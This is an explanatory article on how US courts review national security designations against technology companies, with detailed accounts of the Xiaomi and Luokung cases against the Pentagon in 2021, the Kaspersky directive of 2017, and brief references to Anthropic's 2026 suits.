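# Judicial review of national security designations against technology companies

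## How American courts review a security designation

US federal agencies can declare a company a threat to national security, or tie it to a foreign military, without first proving the charge to a judge. Such a finding, called a security designation, triggers legal restrictions on dealing with the company. Since 2017 agencies have designated several foreign technology firms, including the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and Xiaomi, and the Chinese drone maker DJI. In 2026 the Department of War (the name a September 2025 executive order gave the Department of Defense) designated an American company, the AI developer Anthropic. Many of these companies sued. The judge in such a suit decides only whether the agency had the power it used, followed the steps the law requires and gave reasons that its evidence could support, not whether the company is dangerous.

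A designation has little effect until a rule attaches a penalty to it, and the two often come from different laws. In 1998 Congress told the Pentagon to list "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, but the Pentagon published no list until June 2020. That November President Trump barred Americans from buying the listed companies' shares, and in January 2021 he gave existing holders 365 days to sell, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

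Other designations work through government purchasing. The agency stops buying from the company and forbids its contractors to use the company's products in their work for the agency. The company can lose much more than its government contracts, because customers with federal business may prefer to drop it altogether. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the court in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

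Congress and successive presidents created these powers piecemeal. The main ones are these:

| Power | Who decides | What follows | Which court reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1237 list (1998 law, since replaced) | Secretary of Defense | Ban on American investment, under a 2020 executive order | District court |
| Section 1260H list (2021 law) | Secretary of Defense | Limits on Pentagon contracting, phased in from June 2026 | District court |
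| Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Secretary of Defense or a service secretary | Exclusion from sensitive Pentagon systems | District court |
| Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Head of the purchasing agency | Exclusion from the agency's technology contracts and subcontracts | D.C. Circuit only |
| Binding directive on federal computer security | Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies must remove the product | District court |
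| Covered List of telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission, on a finding by a security agency or Congress | No federal subsidy for the equipment, no approval of new models | A federal appeals court |
| Foreign investment review | President, advised by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Blocked or reversed purchase of a business | D.C. Circuit, but not on the President's own findings |
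| Commerce Department rules on foreign technology | Secretary of Commerce | Ban on selling or using the product in the United States | District court |

The court that hears the challenge, shown in the table's last column, affects how a case unfolds. In a district court, a single judge hears the suit and can block the designation within weeks, and that ruling can be appealed. Under Section 4713, the company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may hear the challenge. The Pentagon used both Section 3252 and Section 4713 against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on the same day, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. The table leaves out the Commerce Department's Entity List, a well-known list that restricts exports to the companies on it. Congress has barred most court challenges to that list. A 2018 law exempts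 export control decisions from ordinary review, which leaves a listed company with little beyond constitutional claims.

### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

Most designation suits rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which federal courts review agency actions. It directs judges to set aside an action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance ...". The standard account of what "arbitrary" and "capricious" mean comes from Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), a Supreme Court case about seat belts and airbags.

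In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seat belts, which fasten themselves. It expected airbags in 60 percent of cars. By 1981 the industry planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, and drivers could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. NHTSA decided that the rule might add little safety for its cost of about $1 billion, and repealed it. The insurer State Farm sued.

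Writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White found the repeal of a car safety rule arbitrary. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." An action normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise.

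NHTSA's complaint about detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting them, but not to give up on airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Its published explanation did not discuss an airbags-only rule, and all nine justices agreed that this omission invalidated the agency's decision. White added that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because its existing rule already included them.

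The justices split five to four on the belts, and this half of the case bears more closely on security decisions because it concerned a forecast. NHTSA said it could not predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. Surveys had found that use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but those cars would not start unless the belt was fastened, and their buyers were not typical. White wrote that the agency could judge how far such surveys generalize and could act on serious doubts, but that it could not justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty." NHTSA had overlooked a plain difference between the two kinds of belt, which is that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it again. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting on this point with three colleagues, thought the agency's explanation was good enough. Pierce (2026)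 revisits his further argument that a change of administration is itself a reasonable ground for an agency to reassess costs and benefits.

A judge reviewing a designation starts with the criteria Congress wrote, finds the facts the agency relied on, and looks for the reasoning that connects them. A memo that repeats the criteria, mentions some facts and declares that the company qualifies lacks that reasoning, which was one of the faults the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in the Pentagon's file on Xiaomi. The facts need substantial evidence, a low bar that requires only enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the agency's conclusion, even if others would not. A company sometimes has a stronger argument about alternatives than the insurers had in State Farm, because Congress wrote into both Section 3252 and Section 4713 that the official must determine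 in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

### Reasons given at the time

Courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and they refuse to consider better ones its lawyers come up with later. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it, and the SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock of the new company. The SEC based its refusal on old court decisions about the duties of trustees, but the justices found that those decisions did not support it. The SEC then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway. That experience might have justified it,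 but the Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it acted.

The SEC took the case back, reached the same result, and this time gave its own reasons. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order, adding that an agency must state its basis clearly enough for judges to understand it without guessing. Vacatur, a court's cancellation of an agency action, does not normally stop the agency from trying again. A company that wins because the agency explained itself badly may therefore face the same designation a second time, with a better explanation.

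Under the Chenery rule, the date of a document matters. A reviewing court normally considers only the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The Pentagon gave Xiaomi no explanation when it listed the company and disclosed its decision memo only after Xiaomi sued, but the memo was still part of the record because the Pentagon had relied on it in making the decision. Judges may use a sworn statement that an official writes during the lawsuit to understand the record, but not to supply a reason that the record lacks.

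An official may instead give a reason at the time that is not the real one, which is called pretext. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Chief Justice John Roberts first held that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence. The Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records, which would have required it to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding the question would have cut that number to 13.8 million, but the Bureau predicted that 5.1 percent fewer noncitizen households would respond. Roberts concluded that weighing these considerations was Ross's job.

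Roberts then examined how the decision was made. Ross began working to restore the question about a week after taking office. His policy director, who saw it as his task to "find the best rationale", approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office at the Justice Department. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers took an interest later, and only after Ross had called the Attorney General. Roberts wrote that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" (quoted in Courthouse News). He sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, and with printing deadlines near, the administration dropped the question.

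The ruling gives companies only limited help. Roberts wrote that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one, and that politics, foreign relations and national security routinely shape decisions without invalidating them. Judges may look into an official's motives only on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The challengers in the census case had more than 12,000 pages of internal papers, and Roberts called it rare to review a record that full. A company challenging a designation will seldom have as much evidence, so its best hope is that officials have explained themselves in public. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on what officials had posted and done in the days around the designation.

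### Where judges defer, and where they do not

Deference is the weight a court gives to the government's own judgment. State Farm requires courts to defer considerably, and they defer more in security cases. In Xiaomi's case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the standard "heightened deference", and took it from earlier challenges by Islamic charities whose assets the Treasury had frozen. One argument for this standard is that judges do not run intelligence services and cannot easily tell a weak warning sign from a strong one. Another concerns who is accountable for a mistake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case on aid to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court accepted that the government need not connect all its evidence conclusively before judges give weight to its conclusions about a threat.

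Courts treat the meaning of a statute differently from questions of fact and prediction, such as whether a company's software could carry a hidden function or whether a foreign government would use its access. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may find the agency's reading helpful, but they may not adopt it just because the text is ambiguous. Bolinder (2026) stresses that a court must therefore decide whether the agency acted within its legal authority before it applies *State Farm*.

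A company is more likely to win by disputing what the law means than by disputing the government's assessment of the security risk. If a law covers firms "affiliated with" a foreign military, for example, the judge decides what "affiliated" means and gives no special weight to the Pentagon's views on Chinese industrial policy in doing so.

The line between questions courts decide themselves and questions on which they defer is not always clear. Congress sometimes expressly gives the judgment to an official, as when it lets an agency head act on finding that exclusion is "necessary to protect national security". Under *Loper Bright*, the court then checks that the official stayed within the grant of authority and reasoned sensibly, and otherwise defers. Applying a legal term to disputed facts also involves both kinds of question. The San Francisco judge held that Anthropic did not meet the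 definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252. A month later the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that the company's model posed such a risk under the differently worded Section 4713.

### Notice, reply and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and for a company this usually means notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. Some designation laws require these steps. Under Section 4713 the agency head must notify the supplier and let it respond before making the determination. If an urgent security interest requires it, the agency may act first but must give notice and hear the reply as soon as practicable afterwards.

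Section 3252 requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials, put the determination in writing and inform committees of Congress, but it does not require anyone to tell the supplier beforehand. The San Francisco judge suggested that this was probably because Congress had in mind hostile foreign actors, most of whom have no due process rights.

A foreign company can acquire due process rights through its ties to the United States. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit extended them to an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had linked to a terrorist organization, because the group had an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account. Property gives a company another basis for claiming due process. It is harder to sue over the damage a designation does to a company's reputation, because courts generally also look for a change in legal status, such as a bar on federal contracts.

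In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit decided what process the government owes a company whose property is at stake. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, close to airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and the government did not show the company its evidence. The government argued that the foreign investment law shields the President's decision from review. The court agreed that it could not review the decision itself, but held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. It ruled that Ralls should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property. The parties settled in 2015. A company that wins on these grounds gets a fairer process, but the government can still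 reach the same decision.

Ralls had no right to the classified part of the file, and neither does anyone else in its position. The government gives that material only to the judges, who read it in chambers (*in camera*) and without the other side present (*ex parte*), so the company's lawyers must argue against evidence they have never seen. The law on emergency economic powers, the basis for the 2020 investment ban and many sanctions, expressly allows this, and the D.C. Circuit has approved the practice in terrorism cases. This is a serious handicap, because the company might have had an innocent explanation that a judge reading alone cannot supply. Where they can, courts reduce the handicap by deciding on the public evidence, as the Supreme Court said it had done in TikTok's case in 2025.

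### Blocking a designation while the case is pending

A designation can ruin a business long before a court reaches a final judgment, so the early dispute is often over a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the action while the case continues. The company must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The last two factors merge when the government is the opponent. The test takes its modern form from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmentalists sought to protect whales by restricting the Navy's use of sonar. They lost, chiefly because the justices gave more weight to the Navy's need for realistic training than to the harm to the animals.

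Financial losses do not usually count as irreparable harm, because a court can award damages later. That reasoning often fails in suits against the federal government, because the APA does not allow damages and a company that eventually wins cannot recover what it lost while the case was pending. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this argument in Xiaomi's case and also found that the harm to the company's reputation was irreparable.

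In an appeals court, the equivalent order is a stay pending review. The factors are nearly the same, but judges can weigh them very differently. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic a stay, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. The court did expedite the case and heard argument within six weeks.

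### Other routes

A company can also argue that an official acted beyond statutory power. The APA covers this claim against an agency but not against the President, who is not legally an agency. A company challenging an executive order therefore has to show that he had no authority for it at all, and courts seldom agree. Due process claims follow Ralls. A company may also claim that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views. Motive is part of what the company has to prove, so the judge examines it directly instead of waiting for a strong showing of bad faith. The two courts that ruled on Anthropic in 2026 disagreed about motive. The San Francisco judge found retaliation for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. When Congress names a company, the APA does not apply, because it covers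 only agencies. The company may then invoke the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without trial. It must persuade a court that the law is a punishment. A law that only guards against a future risk does not qualify, even if the company loses its American business.

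## Xiaomi and Luokung: two companies removed from the Pentagon's list in 2021

In the spring of 2021 Rudolph Contreras, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the Pentagon's listings of two Chinese technology companies. He ruled for Xiaomi, one of the world's largest smartphone makers, in March and for Luokung, a small mapping company, in May. In both cases he found that the Pentagon had read Section 1237, the law authorizing the list, too broadly and had too little evidence. The government dropped both listings before he reached a final decision.

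### A law that lay unused for two decades

Congress passed Section 1237 in October 1998. Concern was then growing about renewed American engagement with China, according to the Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. The original law covered firms named in Defense Intelligence Agency publications and firms that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), owned or controlled. As Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), by 2004 lawmakers thought that this missed a class of firms helping to modernize the Chinese military, and they widened the definition.

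From then on the Pentagon could list a company that the PLA or a Chinese government ministry owned or controlled, or that was "affiliated with" either of them. It could also list a company owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with China's defense industry. A company's own affiliation was therefore enough if it was with the PLA or a ministry, but not if it was only with the defense industry. Under either test, the company also had to provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and it had to operate in the United States, directly or indirectly.

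Section 1237 also let the President use emergency economic powers against listed companies without first declaring an emergency, and it required the Secretary of Defense to update the list every year. Congress amended the law several times and pressed successive administrations to use it. The Pentagon finally named 20 companies on June 24, 2020, and added 15 by the end of that year. It named nine more, including Xiaomi and Luokung, on January 14, 2021, six days before President Trump left office.

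By then, a listing brought a ban on American investment. Trump had imposed the ban on November 12, 2020, in Executive Order 13959, in which he declared an emergency over military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian companies support the armed forces. He reasoned that Americans who bought shares in these companies were helping to pay for Chinese weapons. The ban covered a listed company's shares, as well as derivatives and other products that track them.

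Trump's ban applied to any company that the Secretary of Defense listed under the Section 1237 criteria, and it took effect 60 days after the listing. Trump added no criteria of his own, so Pentagon officials could cut a company off from American investors by listing it, without hearing from the company.

### The two-page memo on Xiaomi

Xiaomi was the world's third-largest smartphone maker by volume. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and it had earned more than $300 million in U.S. revenue over five years. Two of its founders, Lei Jun and Bin Lin, held three-quarters of the votes. The company sued on January 29, 2021, joined by Lin and two other shareholders, and asked for a preliminary injunction before the ban took effect at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, March 15. Contreras granted it on Friday, March 12.

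The Pentagon's two-page memo rested on two facts from Xiaomi's 2019 annual report. The first was that Lei, the chief executive, had received the title "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which Pentagon officials said helped manage military-civil fusion. The second was Xiaomi's five-year plan to invest in 5G mobile networks and artificial intelligence, both of which the Pentagon had called essential to modern military operations. The government's lawyers told Contreras they did not plan to rely on any other evidence.

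The officials who wrote the memo never cited Section 1237 as the source of their authority, and they misquoted its definition to say that a company qualified if it was itself affiliated with China's defense industry. Contreras was willing to excuse the misquotation as a clerical error, although it removed a step from the legal test. But the memo did not explain how its two facts led to the conclusion that Xiaomi qualified, and he held that this alone made the listing arbitrary and capricious.

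The Pentagon could have answered that finding alone with a longer memo, but the judge also held that the statute did not cover Xiaomi.

### What "affiliated with" means

The government did not argue that the Chinese state owned or controlled Xiaomi, so its case depended on the words "affiliated with". Its lawyers relied on two dictionaries to argue that a company is affiliated with the military if it shares a common purpose or characteristics with the military, or is closely associated with it, typically in a subordinate position. Xiaomi's lawyers used the corporate law definition, under which an affiliate is a company that another company effectively controls, or that has the same owner or controller as another company.

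Contreras called Xiaomi's definition the better reading. The Pentagon uses nearly the same one in its own regulations, and Congress uses it in laws on bankruptcy, telecommunications and consumer finance. Several federal appeals courts had called it the ordinary meaning of the word, and one of them, the Eleventh Circuit, had just rejected the "closely associated" version. Because "owned" and "controlled" are demanding terms, Contreras also doubted that Congress meant the word beside them to cover companies with no such tie.

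The government had a stronger argument than its lawyers made. If affiliation requires common ownership or control, the word adds little to "owned or controlled by", which already appears in the same sentence. The statutes that Contreras cited come from commercial law, where the definition is meant to identify who is behind a company, and a law about military suppliers might reasonably cover other kinds of connection. He also cited a 2020 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that gave some support to a broader reading, since it described affiliation as a "close association" and gave common ownership as an example.

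A judge could have used that opinion to adopt a middle reading, in which a company is affiliated with the PLA if the two work closely together. The government argued for a much broader reading based on a "common purpose" with the state, which almost any Chinese company might be said to have. Even the middle reading would not have supported Xiaomi's listing, since nothing in the memo showed the company working closely with any part of the Chinese military.

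*Chevron* was still in force in 2021, but Contreras did not mention it and interpreted the statute himself. He then applied his definition in a single paragraph. Xiaomi makes civilian products and is run by an independent board and its controlling shareholders. The limited evidence before him showed that its two founders were businessmen who held no government or military post. He concluded that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers.

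### 5G, AI and the founder's award

Contreras also held that the two facts in the memo did not amount to substantial evidence, even with the deference courts give the government in security cases. Xiaomi's main competitors all sold phones with 5G and AI features, and a manufacturer that refused to develop them would soon have been unable to compete. If investing in technology with military uses were enough, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company in the industry. Contreras thought the same logic could even apply to American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

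The award honored private entrepreneurs who had contributed to China's economy. More than 500 people had received it since 2004, including the leaders of an infant formula company and a well-known chili sauce brand. A local district had nominated Lei, and a committee drawn from several ministries had chosen him, so the Pentagon had overstated the industry ministry's role.

Contreras learned most of this from a sworn statement that Bin Lin filed during the lawsuit. A stricter judge might have considered only the administrative record, where the only description of the award was the Pentagon's. But the government did not oppose the filing, and its officials could have looked up the other winners before relying on the award's title.

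At the hearing, the government's lawyers asked Contreras to consider the two facts together, in light of China's policy of military-civil fusion. Agencies often build a sound case from pieces of evidence that would be weak alone, but neither fact here was evidence of a military connection, so combining them did not strengthen the case.

The appeal to Chinese policy deserved more attention. As the Federalist Society explained, Chinese law requires private companies to advance the state's military and economic goals. A company with three or more Communist Party members on its staff must allow a party organization, and in September 2020 the party called for more influence over private business. Outsiders can seldom tell how far the party directs a given company, which is a serious reason to distrust a listing standard that depends on visible control. But that reason applies to practically every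 company in China, and Congress had asked the Pentagon to identify particular ones.

### The harm to Xiaomi and the doubt about the security interest

By February 16, a month after the listing, Xiaomi's share price had fallen 9.5 percent, reducing its market value by about $10 billion, while the shares of comparable companies rose. Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs announced they would stop trading warrants linked to Xiaomi shares (contracts whose value depends on the share price), and the index publisher FTSE Russell decided to drop the stock.

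Xiaomi was also losing customers and staff. A major European customer withdrew from a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would have to concentrate on other brands. Two senior recruits turned down jobs, and the corporate secretary resigned because the ban would affect his pay in shares. Xiaomi also expected to lose access to American capital markets once the ban began. Those markets had supplied a third of the financing it raised in 2020, and it would have had to find about $1.5 billion elsewhere in 2021.

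Contreras accepted these figures as evidence of harm to the company. Xiaomi's shareholders around the world bore the $10 billion loss. Contreras did not rule on the separate complaint of the individual plaintiffs, who objected to the forced sale of Xiaomi shares and the bar on receiving new ones.

The government's lawyers argued that the losses were theoretical, since Xiaomi could raise money from investors outside the United States, and that the losses did not threaten the company's existence. Contreras ruled that a company must show a threat to its existence only if it could recover its losses later. Xiaomi could not, so serious losses were enough.

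Contreras treated the damage to Xiaomi's reputation as a further harm. In 1962 the D.C. Circuit had found irreparable harm in a federal rule that required a producer to label its ham "imitation". Trump's order described listed companies as helping China to threaten the American homeland with weapons of mass destruction, which Contreras thought was far worse than the ham label.

The government argued that an injunction would put the interests of a corporation worth nearly $100 billion above the security of U.S. citizens. Contreras wrote that he was "somewhat skeptical" that weighty security interests were at stake. He reasoned that the Pentagon's two facts were generally harmless, that its lawyers could not identify any technology Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state, and that the Pentagon had left the law unused for almost twenty years before a rush of listings at the end of Trump's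 term.

The years of disuse are the weakest of these reasons. Congress had repeatedly pushed for a list, so the delay shows only that earlier administrations neglected it. The Pentagon had also named 35 of the 44 companies before January, so most of the listings did not come in the administration's last days. The admission about technology transfers is a stronger reason. Section 1237 does not require a transfer, but an injunction depends partly on what the government could lose while a case continues, and its lawyers could not name a specific loss.

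Xiaomi had also claimed that the Pentagon violated its right to due process. Contreras did not need to decide that claim, though he noted that the company had raised serious concerns and that the government had conceded many of Xiaomi's points.

### Luokung's misspelled name

Luokung, whose shares trade on Nasdaq, appeared on the January list as "Luokong Technology Corporation". It and two American shareholders sued on March 4 and asked for an emergency order. According to Willkie (2021), they argued that Luokung was a private company, not a state-owned one, and pointed to a Treasury license that let Americans keep trading until May 27 in companies whose names closely but not exactly matched names on the list.

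On March 9 the Pentagon removed the misspelled entry and listed Luokung under its correct name. This restarted the 60-day period before the ban, which moved the ban to May 8 and made an emergency order unnecessary. According to Willkie's *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021), Luokung complained in its revised suit that the Pentagon had corrected its mistake only after the company went to court.

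Luokung got to see why the Pentagon had listed it. Its lawyers, Dorsey & Whitney (2021), noted in March that the Pentagon had published its reasons for only one listing, Xiaomi's. Companies other than these two faced the ban without knowing what claims they had to answer.

### What the Luokung ruling added

Judge Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021) on May 5, three days before the ban was due to take effect. He again granted a preliminary injunction, found general faults in the Pentagon's memo, and held that the listing probably exceeded Section 1237 and lacked substantial evidence. According to the Federalist Society, the Pentagon relied on five pieces of evidence. Some concerned technologies with military uses, as with Xiaomi, but others concerned Luokung's work with organizations that had ties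 to the Chinese state.

Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Pentagon was most troubled by Luokung's supposed moves into space systems and its possible future contracts with a national mapping center. These were better grounds for suspicion than Xiaomi's interest in 5G, because armed forces need maps and satellites to find and hit targets, and the customer would have been a government body.

Luokung's case was therefore a harder test of the definition of affiliation than Xiaomi's. The government again argued that "affiliated with" covered looser connections than common ownership or control, and Contreras again rejected that argument. He wrote, as quoted by the legal publisher JD Supra, that the government's definition had "almost no limiting principle" and "would potentially encompass all Chinese government contractors". On his reading, doing business with the Chinese state does not make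 a company its affiliate. He had not needed to decide this for Xiaomi, because the Pentagon had not cited any such business.

This is a sensible reading of the words, but it leaves a large gap. A private company could do most of its work for the PLA under contract and still not be an affiliate, because the PLA would neither own nor control it. Congress had widened the law in 2004 to reach firms engaged in military modernization, and such a contractor is the obvious example. A rule based on how close the relationship was, and how much of the company's business it made up, would have covered the military contractor and left out the firm that sells the government ordinary maps. Neither side proposed such a rule, as far as the published accounts show, and the Pentagon's evidence on Luokung would probably not have satisfied it either.

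The file was weak because much of it concerned things that had not happened. In the passage Freifeld quoted, Contreras wrote that the space projects and mapping contracts "do not appear to have materialized" and were unlikely to do so before he could decide the whole case. The government had also failed again to identify a single transfer of technology to the Chinese state. His remark about timing concerns what the government would risk by waiting a few months. It does not mean that such contracts would be harmless or that the Pentagon could never consider a company's plans. An agency that must prevent a danger has to act on forecasts, but it needs evidence that the company is likely to do what the agency fears, and press releases about ambitions are poor evidence of that.

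The effects on Luokung were more immediate than those on Xiaomi, whose shares would have kept trading in Hong Kong regardless of what Americans did. Nasdaq had decided to delist Luokung and planned to suspend its shares on May 7. It withdrew that decision after the ruling, and the shares rose by nearly 20 percent. The Treasury confirmed on May 6 that it would not enforce the ban against the company, according to Willkie's *OFAC issues frequently asked question related to Luokung Technology Corp* (2021).

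Other companies on the Pentagon's list were removed from American exchanges, including the chipmaker SMIC and the oil company CNOOC. JD Supra reported in May that the New York Stock Exchange had just filed to remove the three largest Chinese telephone carriers.

### How the listings ended

On May 11, 2021, six days after the Luokung ruling, the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off its list. The government could have continued the case and sent Contreras a fuller record, or appealed. By settling, it avoided a final judgment on what Section 1237 meant while 42 other listings rested on the same law. The settlement also left Xiaomi with only a finding that it was "highly likely" to win.

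Luokung's listing ended when President Biden replaced the ban. According to Asian Legal Business' *Dorsey Represented Luokung Technology in Its Removal from U.S. CCMC list*, his Executive Order 14032 of June 3 superseded Trump's order and barred Americans from investing in 59 named companies from August 2. Luokung was not one of them. The company announced that it and its shareholders no longer faced any restrictions, and it dropped its suit in mid-June, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*.

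Biden's order also put the Treasury in charge of choosing companies and changed the criteria. The Treasury can list a company that works, or has worked, in China's defense or surveillance technology industries, or one that such a company owns or controls. This covers military contractors that would have fallen outside Section 1237, because the Treasury has to show what business a company is in rather than prove an affiliation with the PLA or a ministry. A company's business is much easier to establish from public documents, and the Luokung ruling has little relevance to that question.

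The Treasury, which has run sanctions lists for decades, was also likely to gather better evidence. After the Xiaomi ruling, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2021) had predicted that companies named by the Treasury would face more evidence because the department's process for adding names is more rigorous.

### What the two wins settled

Contreras wrote both opinions within two months and decided only that each company was likely to succeed, so the second opinion is not independent support for the first. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and the D.C. Circuit never ruled on either case. The injunctions protected only Xiaomi and Luokung, so any other company on the list would have had to bring its own suit on its own facts. Morrison Foerster warned in March that a challenge by a company with closer ties to the Chinese government might end differently.

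Contreras's reading of the statute did not limit the Pentagon for long. On January 1, 2021, two weeks before the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, Congress enacted the successor law, Section 1260H. It covers "military-civil fusion contributors", a category that includes companies affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology through "research partnerships and projects", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). Under that law, a partnership can therefore amount to affiliation. In December 2024 Congress added companies "affiliated with" the PLA and other state bodies, and defined the phrase as being "in close formal or informal association" with them, which is close to the dictionary meaning that Contreras had rejected in both cases.

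Some critics of the rulings also wanted Congress to lower the standard of evidence. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, testified that Congress could amend the definition to give the Pentagon more flexibility and a lighter burden of proof. The Federalist Society's commentary suggested copying the standard for the Commerce Department's Entity List, under which officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is a threat. Judges reviewing the successor list still require substantial evidence, so the rulings' reasoning on evidence has kept more of its force.

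It is less clear how much of Contreras's reasoning about civilian technology survives. He had held that military uses "cannot be enough" to make a company a Chinese military company. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman, of the same court, upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. According to Shepardson (2025), *China-based Hesai appeals ruling over US linking firm to Chinese military*, Friedman counted the sensors' military applications as part of the evidence, along with Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies. The two positions are compatible, because Friedman was applying the broader law and did not rely on the technology alone. Still, a company can no longer expect to win just by showing that its rivals sell the same technology.

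The demand for accuracy has held up best. When Boasberg blocked the listing of the drug-research company WuXi AppTec in August 2026, he cited the Xiaomi opinion for the rule that the Pentagon must base a listing on reasoned analysis, even in security matters. He also quoted Contreras's remark that such errors "do not inspire confidence" in criticizing officials who had misread a percentage.

Neither Xiaomi nor Luokung won protection against a new listing. The Pentagon may put either company on the successor list if it can show that the company meets that list's criteria, and it would not have to overcome Contreras's definition of affiliation. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) urged the Pentagon to add Chinese firms from several industries, including "consumer smart devices", which is Xiaomi's business.

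## Kaspersky: a designation that Congress turned into law

Unlike Xiaomi and Luokung, the antivirus maker Kaspersky never got a ruling on the reasons for its designation. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's software in September 2017, and in December Congress enacted a broader ban. After that, cancelling the department's order would not have helped the company, so the courts dismissed its challenge. They also rejected its claim that Congress had punished it without a trial.

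### The directive of September 2017

Eugene Kaspersky founded Moscow-based Kaspersky Lab in 1997, and twenty years later its products had more than 400 million users. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the licenses that federal agencies held in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of the company's annual U.S. sales.

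In May 2017 the heads of six intelligence agencies told senators that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their own computers. In July Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security offering any information it wanted, and an official replied in August that the department would be in touch. He next heard from the department on September 13, when Acting Secretary Elaine Duke issued the directive.

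Duke acted under a 2014 law on federal computer security, which lets the Secretary order agencies to deal with a "known or reasonably suspected" risk. She therefore did not have to show that anyone had misused the software. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The directive, published by CISA as *BOD 17-01*, did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

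The department was mainly concerned about the access that antivirus software needs. Such software runs with the highest privileges on a computer and can read almost any file. Whoever controls it can copy a file under the pretext of checking it for viruses, ignore a malicious program, or install one disguised as a security update. Kaspersky's products also sent data from users' computers to servers in Russia or accessible from there.

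Officials added that Russian law let the FSB, the country's security service, intercept traffic on Russian networks and compel companies to help it. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky had graduated from a KGB-sponsored institute and worked for the defense ministry, and press reports said he was still close to intelligence officers.

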